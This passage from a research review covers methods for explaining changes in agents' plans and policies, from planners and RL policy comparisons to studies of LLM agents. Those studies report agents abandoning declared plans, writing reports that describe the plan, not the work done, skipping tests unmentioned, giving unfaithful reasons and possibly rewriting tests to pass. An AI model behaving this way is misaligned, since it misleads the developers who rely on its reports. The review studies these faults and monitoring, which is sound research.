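The robot could also begin by asking "Did you know that the tunnel is closed?" and skip that part of the explanation if the answer is yes. In 19 of 30 test problems, however, the questions and explanations together contained more items than telling the person everything, and they contained fewer in only four. When the fact is as short as "the tunnel is closed", the robot may as well state it. Asking makes more sense if the answer will be useful again, for example with a technician who works with the robot every day.

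Krarup and colleagues' system doesn't need to estimate the person's beliefs, because the person suggests an alternative and the planner tests it. But the person has to know that there is something worth asking about. A technician who never sees the robot turn towards the lift will not ask why it did, even if the delay affects them.

### Holding the conversation with a language model

Most people cannot phrase a question as a constraint on a planning model. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns the person's question into a formal query, a separate program computes the answer, and another language model puts the answer into ordinary language. The language models also suggest questions and handle follow-up questions, but they do none of the planning.

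The program explains conflicts between goals by finding minimal sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together, and minimal sets that the person could drop to make the rest possible. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and dinner are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the program replies that they would have to cancel the match.

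This would help with changes that force an agent to give something up. If a queue for the lift left the hospital robot time for only two of its three deliveries, the robot could tell the staff which deliveries clashed and let them choose. But the program does not check for false beliefs. Someone who thought the tunnel was open would learn which deliveries clashed but not why there was so little time.

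Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals with different values and 224 conflicts between them. About half the participants typed questions freely or picked from the language model's suggestions. The others chose questions from a fixed list and received answers in standard wording. Average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 out of 27 with the language models and 20.5 without. People who used the language models asked half as many questions (11.4 instead of 22.8) and rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. As in other experiments on explanation, higher ratings did not come with a clear improvement in performance.

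A single question to the language models often triggered several formal queries, so these participants received more information for less effort. The system had suggested most of their questions (61.7%). This probably made the conversation easier, but it also gave the system a lot of influence over what people asked. An agent that suggests questions about its own change of plan could steer people away from awkward questions without saying anything false.

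Either translation can introduce errors. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Most failures led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to an answer without the formal query it needed. They did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed answer. The formal program can guarantee which goals conflict, but it cannot guarantee that the sentence the person reads describes the conflict correctly.

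## Computational studies of learned policies: showing how behaviour changed

In formal planning, someone has written down what each action requires, so these methods can identify the fact that made a plan fail. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results, usually has no such list. Its policy is a neural network, which turns observations into actions using many adjustable numbers called weights. If the hospital robot worked this way, it could turn from the locked corridor to the lift without any stored fact, cost or plan to give as its reason.

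Such a turn can have three causes. The robot may be following the same policy as before and reacting to a new state. A controller may have switched it to another policy, for example from a fast way of driving to a cautious one. Or someone may have trained the policy further, so that the robot now acts differently in the same situation.

Updates are the hardest of these to check, because the network uses the same weights in many states. Correcting the robot's behaviour at one door can change what it does at another door that nobody is watching.

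### Finding the states where two policies disagree

One solution is to search for situations in which the old and new policies act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, present a program that does this for any two agents with Q-values, which are an agent's own estimates of the total reward it will collect if it takes a given action now. The program works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, performs the task. At every step, the program asks the other agent what it would do.
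2. If the two choose different actions, the program records a disagreement state. It lets the other agent continue from there alone for a few steps, then brings it back to follow the leader again.
3. After several runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
4. The program ranks the disagreements and shows the most important ones as short clips, with both agents on the screen at once.

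To rank a disagreement, the program compares the states that the two agents end up in:

Importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, after the program rescales each agent's estimates to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot has to get from A1 to D1 on the small grid below. Under the old policy, it drives straight through a wet patch at C1, so the staff correct the policy so that the robot goes round. The update also has a side effect at A3, where the robot now drives into the wall and stays where it is.

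| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right, now left | Right | Right | Down |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Down |
| 1 | Right (start) | Right, now up | Right (wet patch) | Goal |

Both policies go right at A1, so the program records nothing there. At B1 the old policy goes right and the new one goes up, which makes B1 a disagreement state. If the program follows each agent for five steps, both reach the goal. The formula uses only the states where the agents end up, so if both agents value the goal at 1, the importance is |2 − 2| = 0, even though the whole point of the update was to avoid the wet patch.

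At A3, the old policy reaches the goal in five steps while the new one remains stuck. If A3's value is 0.5 under the old policy and 0.3 under the new one, the importance is 2 − (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.2, so this fault ranks first. But the program finds it only if a run passes through A3, and no run from A1 does. To find such faults, a developer would have to start runs from many different squares.

Amitai and Amir had a good reason to ignore what happens on the way. Two cars may overtake a third on different sides and then carry on exactly as before, and few people would need to see the difference. In the wet patch case, however, the staff care about the route itself, so a measure should also count the rewards and penalties along the way.

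In one study, 74 people watched clips of pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw disagreements, moments when the two agents would choose different actions, while the other saw separate highlights of each agent, taken from moments when its choice of action mattered most. The group that saw disagreements was significantly better at picking the stronger player in all three pairings. The highlights misled some viewers, who thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping between logs.

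The people who saw disagreements were not significantly more confident or satisfied, so ratings again failed to reflect an improvement in judgement.

A second test, with 45 people and simulated motorway driving, had less clear results. Participants judged which of two agents gave higher priority to, for example, keeping its distance. The disagreement clips did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the highlights of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. This is weak evidence that the clips help people understand an agent's goals, as opposed to how well it performs. The agents in both tests were trained separately, with different rewards, amounts of training or ability to see traffic. Versions of one agent from before and after a small update might be harder to tell apart.

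Solomon and colleagues needed the user's scoring rule to find the most revealing board. Amitai and Amir rely on the agents' own estimates instead, which makes their method easier to use on a real system. However, if both agents overrate a dangerous state, the ranking will reflect that error.

### Limiting an update to what a short list can describe

Clips show individual moments, and the viewer has to work out the general pattern. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) try to describe the pattern in words. Their program looks for diverging states, where the two policies usually choose different actions and those actions usually lead to different next states. It finds simple rules that group these states into regions. It then estimates how the new policy affects outcomes the user has chosen, and reports whether each gets better,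 gets worse or the effect is too uncertain to tell.

In one test, an agent crosses a map to reach a goal. According to the explanation, the agent will go north instead of east in one region, and later east instead of south in two others. It will collect more reward this way but spend less time in the part of the map where the user wanted it to stay.

If two policies differ a great deal, the list becomes too long to be useful. Yao and colleagues therefore also restrict the update itself. Their method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies:

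Expected number of changed actions per run ≤ κ

The user chooses a limit, κ, on how much the policy can change, much as keeping plan distance low limits changes to a plan. On the map, the unrestricted update changed the policy in three regions. With κ set to 2, the agent collected less reward but stayed longer in the preferred area, which some users might like better.

The limit covers only changes that come up in an average run. On the small grid, where every run starts at A1, the detour at B1 counts as one change and the fault at A3 counts as none. The method keeps the description of everyday behaviour short but does not limit changes in rare situations. This issue did not arise in the paper's 11-state test problem, because runs could start in any state except the final one.

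Yao and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They assume that someone who knows the old policy will find a list of differences easier to use than a full description of the new one. Narayanan and colleagues found no such advantage in their maze experiment, although their descriptions left out the effects on outcomes, which may be the most useful part.

### The change needed to reach a given score

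A developer may also want to know how an agent would have to behave to do better. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present a method called COUNTERPOL, which searches for a policy π that makes this sum as small as possible:

|J(π) − R| + k × D(π₀, π)

J(π) is the policy's average score and R is the target score. D is the KL divergence between π and the original policy π₀, a standard measure of how much their action probabilities differ. k sets how heavily the search penalises departures from the original. The program runs the current policy, adjusts its weights to reduce the sum, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

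A strong penalty for moving away from the original policy, π₀, can stop the search before it reaches its target. COUNTERPOL therefore replaces π₀ at regular intervals with the policy it has reached so far. This weakens its claim to find the smallest change, because the formula then limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not its total distance from the original.

The method came close to its target scores in three simple control tasks. For instance, a policy that averaged 500 points at balancing a pole fell to 246 when the target was 250. In a moon-landing game, the original policy averaged about 50 points. Its lander started slowly, dropped fast in the second half of the descent and came down near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the lander descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it went into free fall and landed outside them.

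This can show a developer what is limiting an agent's performance, although Deshmukh and colleagues did not test whether people learn this from it. The method also generates a new change instead of explaining one that has happened. To apply it to a real update, a developer could use the updated agent's score as the target. If the updated agent has behaviours that neither the original nor COUNTERPOL's version has, the improvement probably did not require them, and they are worth examining.

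The method is least useful when the target is the highest possible score. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the search is then equivalent to a common way of training agents, so the "explanation" it produces is a better-trained agent.

### Which parts of the network changed

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examines the agent's network instead of its behaviour. It draws the network as circles joined by lines, one line for each weight, with thicker lines for the weights that training has changed more. A second network learns to pick out the changes that matter most to the agent's success.

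Ao and colleagues ran their main test in ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent does jobs such as heating an egg. Learning to open the microwave and learning to take an apple out of it changed overlapping parts of the network. They point out that both tasks require the agent to know where the microwave is. Their analysis connects a change in the policy to the training that caused it, which none of the methods that compare behaviour can do.

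Someone who works with the agent needs to know which decisions changed, and the diagram does not show this. A large change in the weights may leave every action the same, while a small one may reverse a close decision.

The evaluation measured how much the method improved training. When the system also used its analysis to choose what the agent practised next, the agent completed 80% of the household tasks, compared with 4% for a standard training method. On six simpler control tasks, each tested with three training methods, this approach raised the score in 11 of the 18 combinations. These results suggest that the analysis contains information useful for training, but they don't show that a person looking at the diagram will understand the update.

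### Switches between policies

A switch between existing policies is easier to explain in one respect, because it is a definite event. Software can record when it happened, which policy took over and, if engineers wrote the switching rule, which condition triggered it. The autothrottle on flight 1951 had such rules, although the crew could not see them. If the controller that chooses between policies is a learned network, a log can record the switch but not the reason for it.

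The person may also want to know how the switch affects them. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan published a method in 2020 for explaining the trade-offs between competing objectives under two policies. Suppose the hospital robot switches to a cautious policy when visitors fill the ward. Using this method, it might say that it will arrive two minutes later but pass fewer people at close range. Yao and colleagues object that such explanations describe the difference in outcomes but not the different actions that produce it. A technician waiting for a sample may care only about the delay, but an engineer deciding whether the policy is too cautious would also need to see the actions.

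When an agent switches between existing policies, a developer can compare them in advance. Six policies make 15 pairs, and for each pair the developer could prepare clips of situations where the two policies act differently. The clips would show what each switch changes, but the reason for the switch would have to come from the controller's log.

This is harder in hierarchical agents, which learn both a set of skills and a top-level policy that chooses among them. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest using COUNTERPOL to make such an agent unlearn a skill, but leave this to future work.

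### Reading a changing plan inside a network

When the same policy reacts to a new state, there is no second policy to compare it with. An explanation would have to draw on what the agent was going to do before and what it is going to do now. A network trained without a planner does not necessarily represent its future actions, but studies of the puzzle game Sokoban show that some such networks do.

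In Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It cannot pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the agent's later moves from the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square.

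The probes' predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Probes that received only the board position did far worse, so the network had already computed much of the information needed to predict its own moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes that could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

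Bush and colleagues also changed the board partway through a puzzle. In five published examples, they put a wall across a box's planned route, and within a few steps the arrows showed another route. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, but the arrows changed in only three. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. It would then miss better options, like a planner that checks only whether its old plan still works. The researchers designed these puzzles to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the network adapts or fails to adapt.

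A program with access to the arrows could report the old route, the new route and the wall that appeared before the route changed. To confirm that the wall caused the change, it could rerun the same moment without the wall and see whether the old route stayed the same.

The decoded plan can also change while the board stays the same. In one set of puzzles, the agent starts beside a box at the entrance to a corridor that contains another box and target. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor. At first the arrows show the agent planning to do this. If the researchers hold the agent still for a few steps, the planned route extends backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent then plans to push the first box out of the way. Longer corridors take more time. The agent could solve at least half of the shortest ones immediately but needed three extra steps for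 the longest.

In such a case, the agent has only had more time to compute. It has learned nothing new about the world, so an explanation that cited an outside event would be false.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes gives itself more time to plan by walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box. Its decoded plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made it wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent was still making its plan while it circled, though an observer might think it was lost or kept changing its mind.

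### What happened when researchers altered the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity to see whether the agent would follow the altered plan. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route, and edited the activity to favour the long one. In the other two studies, the researchers tried to change single moves in standard puzzles.

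| Study and test | Success with boxes | Success with the agent's own path |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, whole routes, last layer of the network | 80.6% | 98.8% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), single moves, average | 49.3% | 7.1% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), single moves, best of three directions | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), single moves, without probes | 86.3% | 53.2% |

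When Bush and colleagues used random edits of similar strength instead, success rates were at most about 34%, so the decoded plan does influence the agent's behaviour. The much lower figures for the agent's own path in the 2024 study have at least two likely causes. The researchers edited only the square where the agent was standing, which left the rest of the old plan in place. The signals for the agent's path also matter only when it is not pushing a box, and the tests included moves when it was. In most cases, once the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan on the agent, it made a better one and followed it.

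The 2025 study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found parts of the network, called channels, that each represent movement in one direction. The researchers could therefore see how the network builds a plan and did not need probes. The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can replace it. Competing routes for the same box suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

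This explains why a plan changed as well as how, but the cause is not always the one a person would expect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent generally takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends usually meet first, not because the channels measure length. They used this mechanism to make the agent take a longer route. When two routes are equally good, a slight bias in the weights decides between them. "This way is quicker" would be a fair summary of the usual case but false in a tie.

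A plan inside a network may also never reach the agent's actions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, and worked out which move it would choose at each stage of its processing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the winning move at an intermediate stage but then chose a different one. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers counteracted a bias toward safe play in the later stages, the network chose the winning move in 71.7% of such puzzles. A program that reported the intermediate plan would often have announced a sacrifice that the network then did not make.

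This research is much easier with agents that play board games than with most others. The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million weights, and its activity is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look for a plan and can check it against the moves that follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented a word in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. When researchers suppressed that word or substituted another, the line changed. That plan covered a single line of text, whereas a coding agent may change course several times over hours of work.

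## Tests of language-model agents: whether stated plans and reasons match what they do

Most language-model agents write their plans in words, so people can read them without decoding the network. The agent acts, reads the result and, if necessary, writes a new plan. However, the agent's own text may not accurately explain why it changed course.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, describe how this works in an agent that carries out tasks on websites:

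1. A language model turns the request into a list of subgoals, such as filtering products by price, sorting them and selecting the first.
2. The agent works on each subgoal by clicking, typing and searching.
3. A language model checks whether the page now shows what the subgoal was meant to achieve.
4. If the subgoal still fails after several attempts, the agent decides whether it can save the plan. If so, it works out new steps from the last successful subgoal. Otherwise, it writes a new plan from scratch.

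In a test on 104 live-website tasks, one round of re-planning substantially improved the agents' success but made their plans less like the ones people would write. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched a step in an expert's plan fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. So re-planning that helps an agent succeed can also make its behaviour harder for people to predict.

An agent's text can explain a change of plan or policy only if the agent follows the plan it has written and the reason it states for the change is the one that caused it. If the agent doesn't follow its written plan, the plan misleads anyone who reads it.

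### Plans that nothing enforces

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition with three language models on four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The model first chose a type of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list to update along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals or several competing candidates. It then wrote the plan and carried out the task one action at a time. The model could still read the plan as it worked, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

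Afterwards, a program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It counted the plan's structure as preserved only if the agent had completed every step the program could score in the declared order, with or without extra actions in between. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Benchmark | Average steps in plan | Structure preserved, all plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
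|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6.1–7.6 | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 4.8–5.7 | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.6–5.6 | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (websites) | 5.1–6.7 | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

On three of the four benchmarks, agents preserved the plan's structure in fewer than half of the runs, and they generally preserved longer plans less often. Some of that decline is arithmetic, because one skipped step fails the whole plan. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each step in order, it would preserve 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans.

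The percentages are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was about the same. A developer comparing a plan with a list of actions would presumably also find it hard to tell whether the agent had kept to the plan.

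WebArena is the exception, and the reason is unclear. The paper's text gives a higher range of 66% to 69% and describes WebArena's plans as unusually short, averaging fewer than four steps, but its table gives the lower percentages and longer plans shown here. Among plans of four or more steps, each model also did better on WebArena than on the other benchmarks with plans of similar length, so short plans cannot be the whole explanation.

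Oota and colleagues also built software that carries out a plan step by step, so the agent can't abandon the plan's structure. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of its tasks with an unenforced plan. When the software enforced the plan, the model completed 56% with a fixed list of steps, 63% when it could revise the rest of the plan after each step, and 84% with a hierarchy of subgoals. Enforcement therefore helped more when the plan could be revised or was organized into subgoals. It can also make the written plan an accurate record of what the agent is doing, but someone who read only the first version would still need to be told about the revisions.

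### Fading plans and reminders

One reason agents drift from their plans may be that the plan is soon buried under newer text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this in the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B. They replayed the same series of actions and results with and without the exchange in which the model had written its plan, and measured how much the model's activity differed between the two versions before each action. The difference averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, where 0 means no difference.

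The agent had chosen the replayed actions with the plan in view, so even the version without the plan contained traces of it. The difference could therefore fade without the model forgetting its plan. In Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before each action, the difference grew over time instead.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when software shortens an agent's history, as it must on long tasks. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history, but in 22.0% with only the latest messages and its basic instructions. Keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%), and occasional reminders helped only a little (24.7%). An agent evidently needs a record of what it has seen and done as well as its plan.

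Reminders worked better in a much larger study of coding agents. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs with four language models. These agents did not write their own plans. Their instructions told them to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code and then test the fix. The researchers scored compliance by combining three proportions:

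- the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out
- the share that it reached in the right order
- the share of all the phases, planned or carried out, that belonged to the plan

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without testing scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that the reminders stop agents from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. An agent can do such work without skipping any phase, so the compliance score may not reflect this benefit. Their agents also kept their usual history alongside the reminders, whereas Mehta and Datta's agents had lost most of theirs.

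### Sensible departures that go unreported

Agents sometimes do better without the plan. Removing it made all four models fix fewer bugs overall, but each also fixed some bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Many of these extra fixes were due to chance, since the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Excluding those left 4 to 16 bugs per model. Liu and colleagues found that in these cases the agents following the plan had written a faulty test for the bug and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the code directly.

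Similarly, GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier problems even though its instructions included the plan. The bug reports for those problems probably contained enough information to locate the fault. It followed the plan more closely on harder problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance with the plan is not necessary and does not always help.

A developer who expects the test may still need to know that it doesn't exist. The agent could say that it skipped the test because the report already identified the faulty line, and the developer could accept that or ask for the test. Even if the decision to skip the test is sound, failing to mention it is a fault, because the developer may assume that a test now protects the project against the same bug.

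*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A summary should omit routine steps, so this is not a problem in itself. It matters more whether the report describes the work the agent did or the work it had planned.

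To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, action log and report to a sequence of basic action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated:

Drift towards the plan = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

A reported step fits the plan or the log only if it appears there in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, the whole report fits the plan but only half fits the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

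The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log, although reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. An accurate report would resemble the plan less as the work moved away from it. Plan length may partly explain the pattern, since a long plan is harder to complete and more likely to contain whatever the report mentions. If the pattern is real, reports are least dependable when the developer most needs to hear about a change, which fits developers' complaints about agents that misreport their work.

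A visible to-do list might never show a change in an agent's next steps. In 535 sessions where the agent had both a list and plans in its ordinary messages, the two overlapped very little. The agents usually wrote the list early, in terms of the user's request, and described their next few steps later, after they had read the code.

### Decisions that match the action but not the reasoning

An agent that announces a change may not give the real reason for it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) asks separately whether an agent's action matches its stated decision and whether that decision follows from its stated reasoning.

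The agents played poker, where a program can check the reasoning. Before acting, each agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning and the pot odds (the chance of winning needed for a call to break even). It then restated a rule and wrote down its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

Across three language models, the agents' actions contradicted their stated decisions in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. An earlier method, which searched the agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise", had given rates of 22% to 26%. Most of those apparent contradictions arose because the agent had mentioned several options before choosing one.

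The decisions were less faithful to the reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under its rule, it should have raised, but it called and commented on the "marginal strength" of its hand. Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% were similarly cautious. They became about half as common when Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically.

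Haiku's comment about marginal strength may have been its real reason, but the text also gives a reason for a different action, which can mislead a reader. If a hospital robot listed the travel time for every route, restated its rule to take the quickest, and then chose the second quickest because it seemed safer, a technician who read only the rule would misunderstand the choice.

### Replacing the reasoning after a change

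Researchers can find contradictions by comparing texts, but to learn which words influenced an action, they have to change the words and see what the agent does.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this in a small file system. The agent had to move the unlocked log files to an archive without touching the locked ones. From time to time, a background program switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent had to work that out from what it had read earlier.

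The researchers created pairs of histories that were identical except for whether a file started locked. In both, the lock then switched once, so the file ended up locked in one history and unlocked in the other. The agent reasoned about each history separately. The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the two histories and let the agent choose its next command.

Qwen3-8B wrongly moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs when given its own reasoning, and in 39 when given the reasoning from the other history. The agent could still read the correct history, but it acted on the reasoning.

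The swap had little effect on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, up from 7 without the swap. Even when the file was unlocked, the model's own reasoning led it to move the file in only 12 pairs. The swap therefore could not have made much difference, and its small effect does not mean that the model ignored its reasoning. In simpler pairs where the lock never changed, the swap increased the number of wrong moves from 0 to 41 out of 104.

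In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi left the reasoning in place but edited the statements about whether the file was locked. The agent's decision about moving the file changed in only one pair. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion of its reasoning even when the edited statements contradicted it. If the agent had explained that it left the file alone because it was locked, that explanation would have failed the test suggested by Sreedharan and colleagues, which is whether the decision changes when the stated reason does. That failure would not prove the explanation false, since the agent may have used the fact earlier to reach its conclusion and not needed it again.

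Old reasoning can also mislead an agent after a change. In 75 cases, a file became locked after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning again, it moved the file in 31 cases if it could still see its notes and in 10 if it could not. When it could see its notes and reason again, it moved the file in 21 cases. An agent that explains a change by quoting its earlier notes may therefore give a reason that is no longer true.

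### Answers that survive altered reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, seems to have found that an agent's reasoning often makes no difference to its answer. An agent built on GPT-4o reasoned in steps to answer questions. A second model then reversed the first step, and the agent continued from there to a second answer. In one example, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent still reached almost the same answer as before.

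The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of audits overall. The rate was 96% for science questions and 92% for general-knowledge questions, but only 20% for mathematics questions. These figures are uncertain because the experiment's description mentions 500 questions, while the overall result comes from 30 audits and the percentages for the three subjects would require at least 40.

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", which has no influence on the answer. The experiment does not establish this, because the agent could rewrite everything after the altered step, and it often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. An agent that rejects a false statement and then reasons to the right answer may well be using its reasoning.

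The two sets of results are compatible once one takes into account what each agent could do after the alteration.

| What the researchers altered | Could the agent correct it in later reasoning? | Could it know the answer without reasoning? | Effect on the action or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the reasoning about a locked file | No | Rarely, as it had to combine events | Large, if the two pieces of reasoning led to different actions |
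| Only the statements about the lock | No | Rarely, but the conclusion was still in the text | Almost none |
| First step of a science or general-knowledge question | Yes | Often, from its training | Small |
| First step of a mathematics question | Yes | Less often | Large |

Reasoning appears to matter most when the agent has to work out something it doesn't already know. Many changes of plan are like this because they depend on something the agent has just discovered, such as a failed test or a missing file. Other changes may come from habit. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents had preferred ways of working and sometimes followed them against instructions. If an agent skips a test out of habit and then says the test was unnecessary, that explanation may have had as little influence as the reasoning about climate change.

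None of these experiments tested the reasons agents give for switching plans. They also used models that are small or well behind the best now available. The researchers could read the agent's full reasoning, which people who use an agent often cannot. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any of the agent's private reasoning, and these passages were so short that they were probably summaries.

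Researchers could test an agent's stated reason fairly directly by returning it to the moment before it changed its plan. Suppose a coding agent stops fixing the code and rewrites a test instead, explaining that the test contains an error. Researchers could run the agent from that point 20 times with the error left in and 20 times with it corrected, since the same agent can behave differently each time. If it rewrote the test in 16 runs with the error and 2 without, the error was probably the real reason. If it rewrote the test in 16 runs with the error and 15 without, it probably did so for another reason, such as to make the test pass.

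### Checking the reasons against the trace

Rerunning every change would take a lot of compute, so developers also try to check explanations using the trace alone. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* uses several language models as judges. One of them grades the quality of the plan, including whether the trigger for each re-plan justified the change.

The judge is not yet dependable. Human experts marked 14 errors in plan quality across 59 test traces. The judge found 10 of them, but only 37% of the errors it reported matched one the experts had marked. Some of the others may have been real errors that the experts missed. The 14 errors covered every kind of poor plan, so the test is weak evidence of how well the judge assesses re-planning in particular.

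A judge of this kind also works only if the trace shows the agent's plan, so the researchers did not use it on two other agents, one for coding and one for data analysis, whose traces showed no plan. Even a perfect judge could establish only that a trigger occurred and would have been a good reason for the change. If a test contained an error, the judge would accept that as the reason for rewriting the test, even if the agent would have rewritten it anyway.

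Checking individual claims against the log should be simpler, but language models can be too lenient. A human reader checked a sample of 99 claims that simple rules could not settle, all from agents' reports, and found that the log did not support 63. The language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a checker accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions about how often the reports were false. When a claim names a file or command, a program can look it up in the log without a language model. This is a good reason to make agents cite the exact result that led them to change their plan.

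Another approach is to check the reasoning before the agent acts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, present a system called SAVER, which works as follows:

1. The agent produces several lines of reasoning in different styles, for example one that starts from the evidence and one that starts from assumptions.
2. An auditor checks each step for problems such as a missing assumption, a contradiction or a conclusion that the evidence does not support.
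3. The system rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults.
4. The agent then chooses one of the repaired lines of reasoning and acts on it.

This system could catch an agent that was about to abandon a working approach because it had misread an error message. Yuan and colleagues tested the system on question answering, not re-planning, and its answers were generally slightly more accurate than those of the best alternatives.

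The repairs could also make an explanation less faithful. If the system replaces a weak reason with a well-supported one but the agent's decision stays the same, the new reason may not be what produced the decision. The explanation would then pass every check against the evidence while hiding that the agent chose on weaker grounds. To guard against this, the system could keep the original reasoning and let the agent choose its action again after each repair.

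### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers could avoid relying on an agent's own account if they could read its reasons directly from the network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that turning a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable for the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some of the monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products build on these tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to serve as a main defence.

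Mehta and Datta examined 31 runs in which the agent had strayed far from its plan. In about three-quarters of them, the plan's measurable effect on the model's activity had almost disappeared before the agent first departed from the plan. Across all 31 runs, this happened an average of four or five steps before the departure. A monitor that could detect this loss during a task might prompt the agent to announce that it was about to change course. However, measuring the effect required a second replay of each run without the plan, so the method was not a working monitor.

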